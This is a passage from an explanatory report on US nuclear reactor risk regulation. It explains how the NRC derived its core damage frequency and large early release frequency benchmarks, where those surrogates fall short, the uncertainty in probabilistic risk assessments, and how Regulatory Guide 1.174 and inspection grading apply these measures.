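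LERF came from industry. In 1995 the Electric Power Research Institute published a guide to help utilities use their plants' risk assessments. Under the guide, a release was large and early if the containment had a hole big enough to empty it within an hour, the hole opened no later than four hours after the molten core broke through the reactor vessel, and nothing filtered the escaping material. Unfiltered releases that bypassed the containment also counted. In 1997 the NRC staff defined such a release more loosely, as a significant one that escapes before people close to the plant have evacuated and that could therefore cause prompt health effects. The staff set the LERF benchmark at 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year in the draft of Regulatory Guide 1.174, its guidance on changes to existing plants.

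This reversed the earlier method, in which the Commission set a frequency for a large release and the staff then looked for a release to match it. For LERF, the staff started with a kind of release and derived a frequency from the prompt-death objective. LERF needed no threshold in units of radioactivity, because the timing of the evacuation determined which releases counted.

White reproduces the calculation from the NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure* (2007). A neighbor's total risk is the sum, over every possible release, of its frequency multiplied by the chance that it kills that person:

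risk = (frequency₁ × chance₁) + (frequency₂ × chance₂) + …

The staff simplified this by treating all releases as a single very bad one. It took the chances of death from a Level 3 PRA of the Surry plant in Virginia. For cancer, it also assumed that the containment fails whenever the core is damaged.

| | Prompt death | Fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Objective, per year | 5 in 10 million | 2 in 1 million |
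| Chance of death if the release occurs | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| Highest frequency that meets the objective | 1.7 in 100,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Surrogate after rounding down | LERF of 1 in 100,000 | CDF of 1 in 10,000 |
| Risk to a neighbor at the surrogate value | 3 in 10 million | 4 in 10 million |

A plant exactly at both benchmarks would come to 60% of the prompt-death objective and 20% of the cancer objective.

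White considers the method extremely conservative. The release behind the 0.03 figure contributed only 8% of Surry's calculated risk of prompt death, and the release behind the 0.004 figure contributed about 0.2% of its cancer risk. He also objects that the method assumes one release dominates a plant's risk, which may not be true. This does not make the surrogates unsafe, because applying the worst chance of death to every release can only overstate the total risk, provided that the chance used is the worst and the frequency includes every release that could kill.

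At Surry, neither condition quite held for prompt deaths. One release not classed as early had a slightly higher chance of killing a neighbor, 0.034, and accounted for about a quarter of the plant's prompt-death risk. A strict count of early releases would have excluded it. This made no practical difference at Surry, because the total prompt-death risk was only about 3% of the objective.

The larger weakness is that both estimates of the chance of death come from one plant. Rounding the benchmarks down leaves some room for worse sites. A plant at the LERF benchmark still meets the prompt-death objective if a large early release gives the average neighbor no more than a one in 20 chance of prompt death. A plant at the CDF benchmark meets the cancer objective if the average neighbor's chance of a fatal cancer after core damage is no more than one in 50. Whether a site stays within those margins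 depends on its weather, population and evacuation plan, which the surrogates were meant to spare analysts from modeling.

For CDF, the calculation checks the number but did not produce it. The advisory committee had proposed a goal of 1 in 10,000 for core melts in 1980, before the QHOs existed. In its 1996 letter it said that a CDF derived from the QHOs could exceed 1 in 1,000, and that the NRC should keep 1 in 10,000 anyway. The derived figure rises quickly once the containment gets some credit. If it failed in only one core-damage accident out of ten, and always after everyone nearby had left, the cancer objective would allow:

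2 in 1 million ÷ (0.1 × 0.004) = 5 in 1,000 per reactor-year

A fleet of 100 such reactors would meet the cancer objective yet have a core damage accident every two years on average, a rate hardly anyone would accept.

The committee therefore wanted the Commission to make the CDF figure a fundamental safety goal. Shirley Jackson, the NRC's chairman, set out the case for and against in a 1997 memorandum that Callan also attached. The case for the change was that the agency already used the figure as if it were a fundamental goal, and that it expressed defense in depth. The case against was that several operating plants did not meet the figure according to their own assessments, and that it was hard to justify by its effect on society. The Commission rejected the change in 2000. The objection about social effect is a real problem if health is all that matters, but the 1986 policy statement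 gave other reasons to avoid core damage even when nobody is hurt, including evacuations, contaminated property and lost public confidence.

### Where the link breaks

According to the 2007 NRC study, which was research and not a staff position, the surrogate values depend on features of current light-water reactors, the water-cooled type used throughout the US fleet. These features include the radioactive material in the core, the size and timing of likely releases, and the emergency plans around existing sites. Even at those plants, the surrogates can mislead because they count core damage and large releases rather than deaths.

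CDF and LERF are figures for one reactor, but a neighbor is exposed to every reactor on the site. With two reactors at the LERF benchmark, the calculation above gives a prompt-death risk of 6 in 10 million, which is over the objective. With six, it gives 18 in 10 million. The study treats the QHOs as limits per reactor-year, so each reactor at the benchmark meets the objective, but a neighbor's total risk can grow with each reactor. Adding up the risks of separate reactors also leaves out accidents that involve several at once. In 2011, a single earthquake and tsunami led to core melts in three reactors at Fukushima. A combined release could give each neighbor a higher chance of death than the releases used to set the benchmark.

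Spent fuel pools fall outside both measures. Operators move used fuel from the reactor to a pool of water, often outside the containment building, where it keeps producing heat for years. If the pool drained and the fuel overheated, radioactive material could escape without any damage to the core. A permanently closed reactor with all its fuel in the pool has a CDF of zero. The NRC study also left fuel handling and storage for later work.

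Long-term contamination is a bigger omission. Large early release frequency excludes any release that begins after nearby residents have evacuated, however much land it contaminates, while large release frequency would include it. The staff dropped the one-in-a-million guideline because it was much stricter than the quantitative health objectives, which is a fair reason if the guideline exists only to prevent deaths near the plant. But nobody showed that it was too strict for protecting land, for which the NRC has no objective.

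Annual averages can also hide short periods of high risk. Callan gave the example of a maintenance state in which operators partly drain a reactor's cooling system. The advisory committee had asked for guidance on cases such as a CDF of 1 in 100 per reactor-year lasting one day. That day would add about 2.7 in 100,000 to the year's total, more than a quarter of the benchmark, but the annual figure could still look acceptable.

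The surrogates lose their meaning in some new designs. One common type of molten salt reactor runs on fuel dissolved in hot liquid salt. It has no solid core to melt, so a CDF of zero would not indicate how safe it is. The NRC study concluded that CDF might not be useful for reactors that are not cooled by water, and that a surrogate suited to every technology was unlikely. It found that even defining an accident by the radioactive material released could be difficult across designs.

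The study proposed comparing the dose from each possible accident with a frequency limit that becomes stricter as the dose rises. This method works for any design, but it tests accidents one at a time. A plant could have hundreds of possible accidents that each pass while their combined risk exceeds a QHO, so the study still required a Level 3 PRA to add up the risks. The designs with the least operating history would therefore need the most elaborate calculation.

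### Keeping prevention and containment separate

LERF combines how often the core is damaged with how often the containment fails, so very different plants can have the same LERF. The NRC therefore has reason not to use LERF alone, even if it tracks the risk of prompt death. The table compares three invented plants and assumes that every containment failure causes a large early release. The last two columns each show the effect of a mistake in the risk assessment. In one case the analysts overlooked accidents that damage the core 5 times in 100,000 reactor-years. In the other they overlooked a weakness that adds five percentage points to the chance of containment failure.

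| | CDF | Chance that containment fails | LERF as calculated | LERF with overlooked accidents | LERF with overlooked weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on prevention | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 6 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Balanced | 10 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.5 in 100,000 | 1.5 in 100,000 |
| Relies on containment | 100 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 100,000 | 6 in 100,000 |

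Each lopsided plant is hardly affected by one of the mistakes, but the other raises its risk to six times the calculated value. The balanced plant's risk is at most 1.5 times the calculated value under either mistake. Since nobody knows in advance which kind of mistake an assessment contains, the balanced plant is the safer choice even though all three have the same calculated LERF. The advisory committee made a similar argument in 1980. It doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than 1 in 10,000, given sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures, so it wanted a separate limit on what happens after a melt. The argument is weaker for events that defeat both layers together, such as an earthquake that damages the core and cracks the containment.

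Choosing which two measures to use is harder. Using CDF with the conditional containment failure probability rules out both lopsided plants, but the containment measure can penalize an improvement because it is a ratio. Suppose the owner of the balanced plant eliminates half of its core-damage accidents, all of which the containment would have withstood. Releases stay at 1 in 100,000 and core damage falls to 5 in 100,000, so the chance of containment failure rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The plant is safer but now misses the objective. In 1990 the Commission told the staff to apply the measure in a way that would not discourage extra prevention.

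CDF and LERF avoid that problem, since better prevention never makes either figure worse. They are also more permissive. The plant that relies on prevention has a CDF a tenth of the benchmark, so it would just meet the LERF benchmark even if its containment always failed. To rule out such a design, a regulator has to require a working containment whatever the calculated frequency of core damage. The Commission did this in 1993 for new water-cooled designs that rely on natural forces such as gravity for emergency cooling. It said that in the more likely severe accidents, the containment should stay leak-tight for about 24 hours after core damage begins and continue to prevent uncontrolled releases after that.

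## How far the calculated risks can be trusted

Both surrogates are calculated in a PRA, so an official who compares a CDF of 5 in 100,000 with the benchmark of 1 in 10,000 needs to know how wrong that CDF could be.

### Uncertainty in data, models and completeness

Failure rates are uncertain because safety equipment seldom fails. If an emergency pump has failed twice in 200 starts, the best estimate of its failure rate is one in 100, but a pump with a true rate of one in 300 or one in 40 could plausibly have the same record.

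Model uncertainty is uncertainty about how the parts of a calculation fit together, such as whether two pumps fail independently. It can be large. In 1986, NRC staff estimates of how often earthquakes would damage the core at Millstone 3 in Connecticut ranged from 6 to 100 in a million per year. The difference came from the choice of hazard curves, which show how often ground shaking of each strength is expected.

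Uncertainty about completeness concerns accidents that nobody put in the event trees. Analysts can express the other two kinds of uncertainty in numbers. They can derive a range for the pump's failure rate from its record, or run the calculation with each rival model and weight the results by their confidence in each model. But they can't assign a probability to an accident they haven't thought of. They could double the total as an allowance, but they would have no evidence that doubling was enough.

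The ranges that analysts can calculate are usually lopsided, which pulls the mean far above the median. Suppose analysts are 90% sure that a plant has no hidden common weakness and a CDF of 1 in 100,000. They give a 10% chance to a flaw that would raise the CDF to 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is:

(0.9 × 1 in 100,000) + (0.1 × 100 in 100,000) = 10.9 in 100,000

The mean is 11 times the median and just over the benchmark. If the analysts put the chance of a flaw at 5% instead, the mean drops to about 6 in 100,000 and the plant passes. The Commission's rule of using means rightly gives weight to the bad case, but whether a plant passes can then depend on the probability that the analysts know least about.

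Analysts often assume that the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve. If the 95th percentile is 10 times the median, the mean is then 2.7 times the median. If it is 30 times the median, the mean is 8.5 times the median.

### The NRC's plant studies

The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually called NUREG-1150, updated WASH-1400 and tried to answer the Lewis reviewers' complaint about the earlier study's error bounds. Contractors assessed five plants of different designs as of March 1988. Where data were scarce, the analysts turned to seven panels of three to ten experts. Trainers warned the experts about overconfidence and had them practice on almanac questions with known answers. Each expert then gave judgments in private, and the analysts weighted all of them equally. A computer drew many sets of values from the resulting distributions and recalculated the risk for each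 set. The NRC acknowledged that the final ranges were subjective because many of the inputs were. The first draft (1987) received about 800 pages of public comments, and the staff changed the analysis so much that it later advised people to stop using the draft's results.

The study's third part, the NRC's *Perspectives and Uses*, gives ranges of core damage frequency (CDF) for accidents that start inside the plant. The 95th percentile was 10 to 100 times the 5th, depending on the plant. At Grand Gulf in Mississippi, the median was about 1 in a million per reactor-year, but the 95th percentile exceeded 1 in 100,000. Reviewers advised caution about any CDF below 1 in 100,000, partly because of events the study had not considered. Despite these ranges, Grand Gulf very probably had a lower CDF than Surry or Sequoyah, but the difference between Surry and Sequoyah was not very significant.

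These ranges are too narrow by an unknown amount because they cover only uncertainty in data and models. The study could not properly measure harmful actions by operators, differences in management's commitment to safety, aging equipment or sabotage. Engineers had also discovered since WASH-1400 that the seals on a reactor's main coolant pumps can fail when they lose their own cooling. Adding seal failures made the estimated frequency of small leaks at Surry ten times higher than in WASH-1400. Surry's overall CDF still fell, partly because the owner had connected safety systems between its two reactors so that each could support the other.

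The contractors analyzed earthquakes and fires at only two of the five plants, Surry and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Two research groups had drawn up different earthquake hazard curves, and the NRC considered both methods fundamentally sound. At Surry, one set of curves gave a mean CDF from earthquakes of about 12 in 100,000 and the other gave 2.5 in 100,000, compared with about 4 in 100,000 from causes inside the plant. The NRC did not estimate deaths from releases caused by earthquakes, because an earthquake that strong would itself kill people and there was no agreed way to estimate how many. Surry's wide margin to the QHOs was therefore calculated without earthquakes, which may have been its largest source of core damage.

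The State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA), which the NRC published in 2012, modeled what happens after core damage. Analysts simulated a few severe accidents at Peach Bottom and Surry in detail. The releases came later and were smaller than in older studies, and the calculated risk of prompt death was essentially zero. If one of these accidents happened, the average person within 10 miles would face an added risk of fatal cancer on the order of 1 in 10,000, compared with the 40 in 10,000 that the staff had used to derive the CDF benchmark. This is good evidence that the older consequence estimates were pessimistic for the accidents SOARCA covered. But the analysts generally excluded accidents less frequent than one in a million per reactor-year, or one in ten million if the release would bypass the containment, and they did not add up a plant's total risk.

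In September 2011 the Commission ordered a broader study, the Level 3 PRA project. The draft summary report completing it came out in May 2026, after 21 other draft reports, according to the NRC's *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 1)* (2026). The staff modeled a real site with two nearly identical reactors as it stood in 2012. They included earthquakes, fires, periods of shutdown, spent fuel pools and dry storage casks. Including the pools addressed an objection from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. In a critique posted online in 2019, the group had complained that risk assessments considered only damage to the reactor core, although the fuel in the pools was also a serious hazard.

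*NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) reports that the project's CDF from all hazards for one reactor at power is 12.5 in 100,000 per year, above the benchmark of 10 in 100,000. Yet the project's 2022 overview found a substantial margin to the QHOs for accidents that begin with internal failures or floods. The two results are compatible because the CDF benchmark is stricter than the QHOs.

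The plant has changed since 2012. After Fukushima, the US industry bought portable pumps and generators under a program called FLEX. In *Industry Comments on NRC Draft Report*, written for the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, Anderson (2026) says that FLEX has roughly halved CDF, which would bring this reactor to around 6 in 100,000. Anderson also argues that the project confirms very large margins to the safety goals across the operating fleet and gives no basis for requiring such complete studies of existing plants. The institute's members would have to pay for those studies. One site is also weak evidence for a claim about the whole fleet, since NUREG-1150 found that features specific to a plant can change its risk substantially.

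### Accident precursors

Core damage is too rare for anyone to check a CDF directly, but near misses are more common. Since 1979, analysts in the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor program have reviewed reports of failures at operating plants. For each event, they calculate the probability of core damage given what had already gone wrong. They call an event a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

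The simple plant has two emergency pumps that each fail one time in a hundred. If it loses normal cooling and pump A fails, only pump B can prevent core damage, so the conditional probability of core damage is 1 in 100. According to the PRA, those two failures should occur together once in 1,000 reactor-years (0.1 × 0.01), or once a decade in a fleet of 100 plants. If they occurred together every year instead, the regulator would learn that the PRA was wrong by about a factor of ten without waiting for core damage. The test is only partial, because the reliability of pump B still comes from the PRA.

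The first results came in 1982, when researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used precursors from 1969 to 1979 to estimate 1.7 to 4.5 severe core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, 34 to 90 times the WASH-1400 figure. The industry disputed the estimate, which was based on only a few hundred reactor-years, including the Three Mile Island accident. Significant precursors later became rare. The only one in the 2000s and 2010s was the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse in Ohio, but it resulted from a kind of neglect that risk assessments model poorly.

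### The argument from the accident record

A simpler check is to divide the number of core melts by the number of reactor-years. Power reactors worldwide have run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years. The usual count includes Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and three reactors at Fukushima in 2011:

5 melted cores ÷ 20,000 reactor-years = 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year

Treating Fukushima as one accident lowers the rate to about 1 in 6,700. Adding three partial melts at early power reactors, Fermi 1 in Michigan (1966) and Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), raises it to 1 in 2,500. WASH-1400 had estimated 1 in 20,000, and many later PRAs gave even lower figures. After Fukushima, critics concluded that PRAs seriously understate the danger. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) records this complaint and a second one,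 that PRAs had failed to predict what happened at Fukushima. George Apostolakis, the NRC commissioner who started the project behind the paper, suspected that the first complaint rested on an oversimplified analysis and the second on a misunderstanding of what a PRA is.

Defenders of PRA object that the worldwide record pools reactors that have little in common. Chernobyl's reactor had an unstable design and no Western-style containment, Fukushima stood on a coast exposed to large tsunamis, and each country had its own regulator. The Three Mile Island meltdown happened before the NRC and the industry improved operator training, control rooms and emergency procedures. An average over all these plants is a poor guide to the risk at a particular American reactor today.

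The objection is sound, but the record can still rule out some possibilities. The table counts Fukushima as one accident because one event caused all three meltdowns, and it uses an assumed total of about 5,000 reactor-years of US experience.

| Assumed average frequency per reactor-year | Expected accidents worldwide | Chance of three or more worldwide | Chance of at least one in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
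| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 | about 0.0001% | 0.5% |

The record of the world's past reactors fits an average accident rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year well, but not 1 in 100,000. The evidence for the United States is much weaker, because one accident in 5,000 reactor-years is compatible with rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000.

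The operating record also cannot prove that the improvements worked as well as PRAs indicate. US reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core melt, which shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 reactor-years without a melt, or more than 300 years for a fleet of 95 reactors. If defenders of PRAs set aside each accident because the reactor's design, site or era was unusual, no accident could count against a PRA.

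The historical rate of 1 in 4,000 is also only twice the Level 3 project's figure of 1 in 8,000 for a US reactor as it stood in 2012, which narrows the dispute. The gap is larger for PRAs that leave out earthquakes and other external hazards.

### External hazards and failures that happen together

The earthquake of March 2011 cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the power grid. A tsunami about 14 meters high then flooded the site, which was designed for waves of less than six meters, and left all but one of its 13 emergency diesel generators unable to supply power. If 12 generators each failed independently one time in a hundred, the chance of losing all 12 would be 1 in 10²⁴. Because a single wave could disable all 12, the real chance was close to the chance of such a wave. Engineers at the plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 meters was possible, but the company had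 not strengthened the site's defenses in time.

A PRA gives the frequencies of classes of accidents and does not forecast a particular one, so Apostolakis had a point. NUREG-1150 did rather well by that standard. It had found that a station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power, was the leading threat to the core at Peach Bottom, a General Electric plant similar to the reactors that melted down at Fukushima. But a PRA that left out tsunamis would have put the frequency of a blackout at Fukushima far too low. NUREG-1150 dropped an external hazard from further study if a cautious estimate put it below about one in a million per year. A few centuries of local records cannot support an estimate that low without a model of the hazard, and the model may be wrong.

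The Level 3 project shows how much shared causes matter even at a site where the two reactors have few systems in common. If core damage at each reactor were independent, the chance of both suffering it in the same year would be:

12.5 in 100,000 × 12.5 in 100,000 = 1.6 in 100 million

Cooper and Kuritzky instead calculate 1.3 in 100,000, about 800 times higher. Earthquakes account for 53% of that figure, and loss of the service water that carries heat away from the plant's equipment accounts for another 25%. The dependence between the two reactors grows with the size of the earthquake. The chance of damage to both cores is about 1 in 20,000 in the mildest class of earthquake, which the site should expect about once in 600 years, and about 90% in a class nearly a thousand times rarer.

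These figures depend on judgment too. Nobody knows how closely failures at the two reactors would match in an earthquake, so the analysts generally assumed that matching equipment fails together, which they considered somewhat pessimistic. For most equipment failures with a common cause at one reactor, they assumed a 20% chance of the same failure at the other, because there were too few real examples to give a better figure. *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2025) estimates releases and health effects from accidents at both reactors for only two scenarios, describes that work as mainly a proof of concept, and does not calculate the site's total risk.

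### Relative and absolute uses

The distinction the Commission drew in 1979 between comparing options and relying on absolute figures still holds. A new generator that halves a plant's CDF still halves it if the analysts have underestimated every accident by a factor of ten. Ranking a plant's weaknesses can likewise be useful even when the total is badly wrong. At Surry, event trees identified small leaks and blackouts as targets for improvement, and the engineers could act on that without a precise CDF.

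Comparing options by their calculated risk fails when the error is larger for some options than for others. If a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) omits flooding, a flood wall appears worthless compared with a new pump. The same omission can make a generator in a basement look as good as one on a hill. Analysts can guard against this by asking which options would look better if a missing hazard were added, but only for hazards they can think of.

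Other decisions depend on the absolute number. A tenfold error in the calculation can change whether a plant meets the CDF benchmark, whether a design should be allowed fewer safeguards because its risk is already tiny, and whether an improvement is worth its cost. In the generator example, the upgrade would avert 0.5 core-damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years if the original CDF was 1 in 100,000, but 5 if the true figure was 1 in 10,000, and its benefit in dollars would also be ten times larger.

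An absolute comparison can still be trustworthy if the margin is larger than any plausible error. Surry's calculated prompt-death risk from internal causes was about 3% of the objective, so the true risk would have had to be more than 30 times higher to exceed it. A core damage frequency (CDF) of 6 in 100,000 is too close to a benchmark of 10 in 100,000 to allow the same confidence. A claimed CDF of 1 in 10 million deserves the least trust, because a single overlooked accident with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 would make the true figure about 100 times higher.

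## Regulatory Guide 1.174 and its five principles

When a plant's owner asks to relax a requirement, the NRC has to judge how much risk the change would add, and a PRA is better at estimating a change in risk than the absolute level. The staff first issued its method for judging such requests in 1998, as Regulatory Guide 1.174. The current version is the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). Owners don't have to follow a regulatory guide, but most do because the staff has already accepted the method in it.

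The guide permits only small increases in risk because the NRC staff wanted reactors to run at "a prudent margin above adequate protection". In theory, the NRC could let a plant drop every requirement that is not needed for adequate protection and whose safety benefit does not justify its cost. The staff rejected that idea because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing, even in a mature industry.

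### From application to decision

The licensee, the company that holds the plant's license, first lists the rules, commitments and equipment that the change would affect, and the original reason for each requirement. Its engineers then analyze the change with both conventional methods and the PRA, and plan how to introduce and monitor it. They may repeat these steps several times before the licensee submits the result, usually as a request for a license amendment.

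The burden of proof lies with the licensee, and the staff reviews the whole application independently. If the request goes beyond positions the staff has already approved, the staff normally expects risk information. A licensee can decline to provide it, and the staff then decides on conventional engineering grounds whether the rest of the application is sufficient. The staff also expects licensees to use the same analysis to find requirements that should be stricter, though licensees have much less financial reason to look for those.

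### What each principle requires

The staff expects an application to satisfy five principles:

- **Compliance.** The change meets current regulations, or the licensee explicitly asks for an exemption. The licensee has to identify the rules involved.
- **Defense in depth.** The change preserves the plant's layers of protection, which the licensee shows by comparing the plant before and after under seven headings.
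- **Safety margins.** The plant still meets the engineering codes that the NRC has approved, and its accident analyses still meet the acceptance criteria in its license. If the licensee proposes new criteria, they must leave enough room for errors in the analysis and data.
- **Small risk increase.** Any added risk is small and consistent with the safety goals. The evidence is normally a PRA calculation of the change in CDF and LERF.
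- **Monitoring.** The licensee tracks the affected equipment closely enough to notice if it performs worse than the analysis assumed, and to correct the problem before safety suffers.

The seven headings for defense in depth cover most of the ways a change could weaken a plant without much effect on its calculated risk. The licensee should preserve a reasonable balance among the layers of protection, from preventing disturbances to evacuating the public. It should not rely too heavily on procedures and people in place of built-in equipment. It should keep backup systems redundant, independent and different from one another, guard against common-cause failures, maintain several barriers around the radioactive material, protect against human error, and still meet the intent of the plant's design criteria. PRA results may support the judgment about balance but cannot be its only basis, because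 a PRA omits unforeseen failures.

None of these headings has a scale, and the industry disliked some of them for that reason. The NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1285* records the Nuclear Energy Institute's complaint that calling them "factors" might be too prescriptive. The staff agreed to call them "considerations" instead. The institute also wanted to delete the one on design criteria, which it found subjective and already covered by the regulations, but the staff refused. The institute asked whether small effects under several headings could add up to a significant loss. The staff said they could and rewrote the guide to make this clear.

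### The acceptance regions

The guide has two charts for the risk increase, one for CDF and one for LERF. Each plots the increase against the plant's existing total and is divided into regions.

| Increase per reactor-year | CDF | LERF | How the staff treats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | below 1 in a million | below 1 in 10 million | considers it without a calculation of the plant's total |
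| Small | 1 to 10 in a million | 1 to 10 in 10 million | considers it only if total CDF is below 1 in 10,000, or total LERF below 1 in 100,000 |
| Larger | above 10 in a million | above 10 in 10 million | does not normally consider it |

A change has to pass on both CDF and LERF. A change that clearly lowers one of these measures passes on that measure, whatever the plant's total. The ceilings on the totals are the usual CDF and LERF benchmarks, and the two lower thresholds are 1% and 10% of those benchmarks. The staff may resist even a very small increase if there are signs that the plant's total is well above the benchmark, and will then want the licensee to concentrate on lowering the risk.

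The boundaries on the charts are "intentionally blurry", and the shading darkens toward them. A PRA is too approximate to distinguish an increase of 9 in a million from one of 11 in a million, so the staff keeps its discretion on both sides of a boundary. A licensee slightly over a boundary can argue that its analysts made pessimistic assumptions, or that the change has benefits they could not calculate. A licensee slightly under a boundary has to supply more detail than one far below it, who may need only a rough upper estimate.

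NRC managers also look more closely at applications near a boundary. They expect such an application to cover the trend in the plant's risk from earlier changes, the extra work for operators, the plant's inspection record, and whether the licensee could get the same benefit with a smaller increase in risk. This gives analysts less reason to adjust their assumptions until the result is 9.9 in a million, since managers examine a result just inside the boundary nearly as closely as one just outside it. The drawback is that a licensee cannot know in advance exactly what the staff will accept.

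Some NRC programs let licensees approve certain changes themselves. In these programs the guidelines are firm limits, and a licensee whose calculation exceeds one must bring the case to the NRC.

### Uncertainty and the quality of the PRA

The staff compares mean values with the guidelines, which addresses most uncertainty about failure rates. Where a model is uncertain, licensees rerun the calculation with reasonable alternative assumptions to see whether the change stays in the same region. An alternative counts as reasonable if the technical community broadly accepts it and its basis is at least as sound as that of the original assumption. This definition keeps the analysis manageable, but it may exclude a warning that only a few experts take seriously.

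If the PRA leaves out a hazard or a mode of operation, the licensee can extend the PRA, accept a stricter guideline, or argue that the omission could not alter the decision. It can also design the change so that it does not affect the risks the PRA omits. For example, a licensee whose PRA does not cover shutdown could limit the change to periods when the reactor is at power. An argument that the omission does not matter has to be stronger when the calculated risk is close to a guideline, because even a small omitted risk could then put the total above it.

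Regulatory Guide 1.200 describes how a licensee can show that its PRA is good enough. It endorses a standard written by two engineering societies and focuses on the PRA's scope, level of detail, technical methods, and how well it represents the plant as built and operated. Outside experts peer-review the PRA against the standard, and the licensee tells the NRC how it has dealt with any findings still open. The requirements are stricter when the decision relies more heavily on the PRA.

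A PRA can pass its peer review and still be unsuited to a particular application. Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, told the NRC in its comments that some applications need a more detailed model of one system than the standard requires, while others need less detail. Under any standard, reviewers who compare a PRA with accepted practice are also unlikely to catch an error in that practice.

### Two applications

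Consider an invented plant with a CDF of 4 in 100,000 and a LERF of 3 in a million. Its owner wants to retire an automatic emergency pump and have workers connect a portable pump by hand when needed. About once in 10,000 years, the plant would get into a situation where this pump is the only thing left that can save the core. The automatic pump fails 1% of the time, and the analysts estimate that the workers would fail 4% of the time:

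added CDF = 1 in 10,000 × (0.04 − 0.01) = 3 in a million

Suppose the change also adds 2 in 10 million to LERF. Both increases are in the "small" region, so the staff also considers the totals. CDF would rise to 4.3 in 100,000 and LERF to 3.2 in a million, each less than half its ceiling. The application therefore meets the numerical guidelines for staff consideration.

The NRC could still refuse the change. Its guide warns that reliance on a program may be excessive when the program replaces an engineered means of performing a safety function, as this owner proposes. The change also creates a new opportunity for human error at a critical moment, and an earthquake or flood that disabled other equipment could also stop the workers from reaching the connection. If the workers failed 15% of the time, the added CDF would be 14 in a million, an increase the staff would not normally consider. The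 reviewers can refuse because so much depends on the 4% estimate, without having to prove it wrong. A proposal to test the automatic pump less often could have the same calculated effect on risk and a much better chance of approval, since the pump would still be there.

Now take a plant with the same LERF but a CDF of 12.5 in 100,000, the Level 3 project's figure. The added 3 in a million is only about 2% of the plant's risk, but the total is already over the ceiling, so the staff would not normally consider the change. The owner has several options:

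- It could scale the proposal down until the increases are very small, and be ready to explain why it should not be reducing the plant's risk instead.
- It could show that pessimistic assumptions account for the excess.
- It could combine the change with an improvement. A new generator that lowered CDF by 10 in a million would turn the increase into a net decrease of 7 in a million.

The parts of a combined request should normally be related, and the owner should not offset an increase in risk from likely events with a decrease in risk from unlikely ones such as earthquakes. Estimates of earthquake risk are so uncertain that an apparent net decrease could easily be a net increase.

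### What licensees use it for

Regulatory Guide 1.177 applies the method to technical specifications, the part of a license that dictates how often operators must test equipment and how long they may run the plant while a piece of it is out of service. Suppose that a plant's CDF rises by 20 in 100,000 per year whenever a certain pump is out for repair, which happens once a year. Extending the allowed outage from 3 days to 14 would add at most:

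20 in 100,000 × 11/365 = 6 in a million

That is a small increase if the plant's total CDF is below the benchmark. The calculation assumes that nothing else important is out of service at the same time, so before using a longer allowance, a licensee must also check the state of the rest of the plant. Other guides apply similar reasoning to pump and valve tests and to pipe inspections.

10 CFR 50.69, a 2004 regulation, lets licensees sort equipment by its importance to risk. Traditionally, anything classed as safety-related received "special treatment", such as extra quality assurance and testing, however little it mattered in a PRA. Under the rule, which followed an exemption for the South Texas plant, a licensee can relax that treatment for equipment of low safety significance, but must also pay attention to significant equipment that the traditional list left out.

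Analysts usually rank equipment with importance measures, such as how much the plant's risk would rise if a component always failed. These measures assess components one at a time, which is a weakness when a licensee relaxes the treatment of hundreds. A valve with two good backups looks unimportant, and so does each backup, but the three together may be vital. The staff's main concern about broad changes is therefore that equipment will deteriorate in ways nobody anticipated, including through common causes. Licensees generally treat a component as highly significant unless there is compelling evidence that it is not.

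It is hard to measure how these programs have affected safety. Licensees keep their monitoring results at the plant for inspectors and do not have to report them to the NRC. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a staff paper to the commissioners, reports that the yearly number of accident precursors across the fleet fell by about 60% over 25 years. Unplanned reactor shutdowns across the fleet since 2020 have occurred at roughly half the rate of the early 2000s. Relaxing requirements evidently did not cause a broad decline in safety, but plants also improved their equipment and maintenance over the same years, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the relaxations.

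### How inspectors grade findings

The NRC also uses changes in CDF and LERF after something has gone wrong. Since 2000, its Reactor Oversight Process has graded inspection findings by color, replacing an earlier system of performance reviews that critics considered inconsistent and subjective. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) gives the thresholds:

| Color | Increase in CDF per reactor-year | Increase in LERF per reactor-year |
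|---|---|---|
| Green | up to 1 in a million | up to 1 in 10 million |
| White | above 1 and up to 10 in a million | above 1 and up to 10 in 10 million |
| Yellow | above 10 and up to 100 in a million | above 1 and up to 10 in a million |
| Red | above 100 in a million | above 10 in a million |

Inspectors grade the licensee's failure, such as a bad maintenance procedure, by the extra risk from the equipment it disabled. The failure must breach a requirement or standard, and the licensee must reasonably have been able to foresee and correct its cause. If a pump breaks through nobody's fault, inspectors don't assign a color grade, though the NRC may deal with it in other ways.

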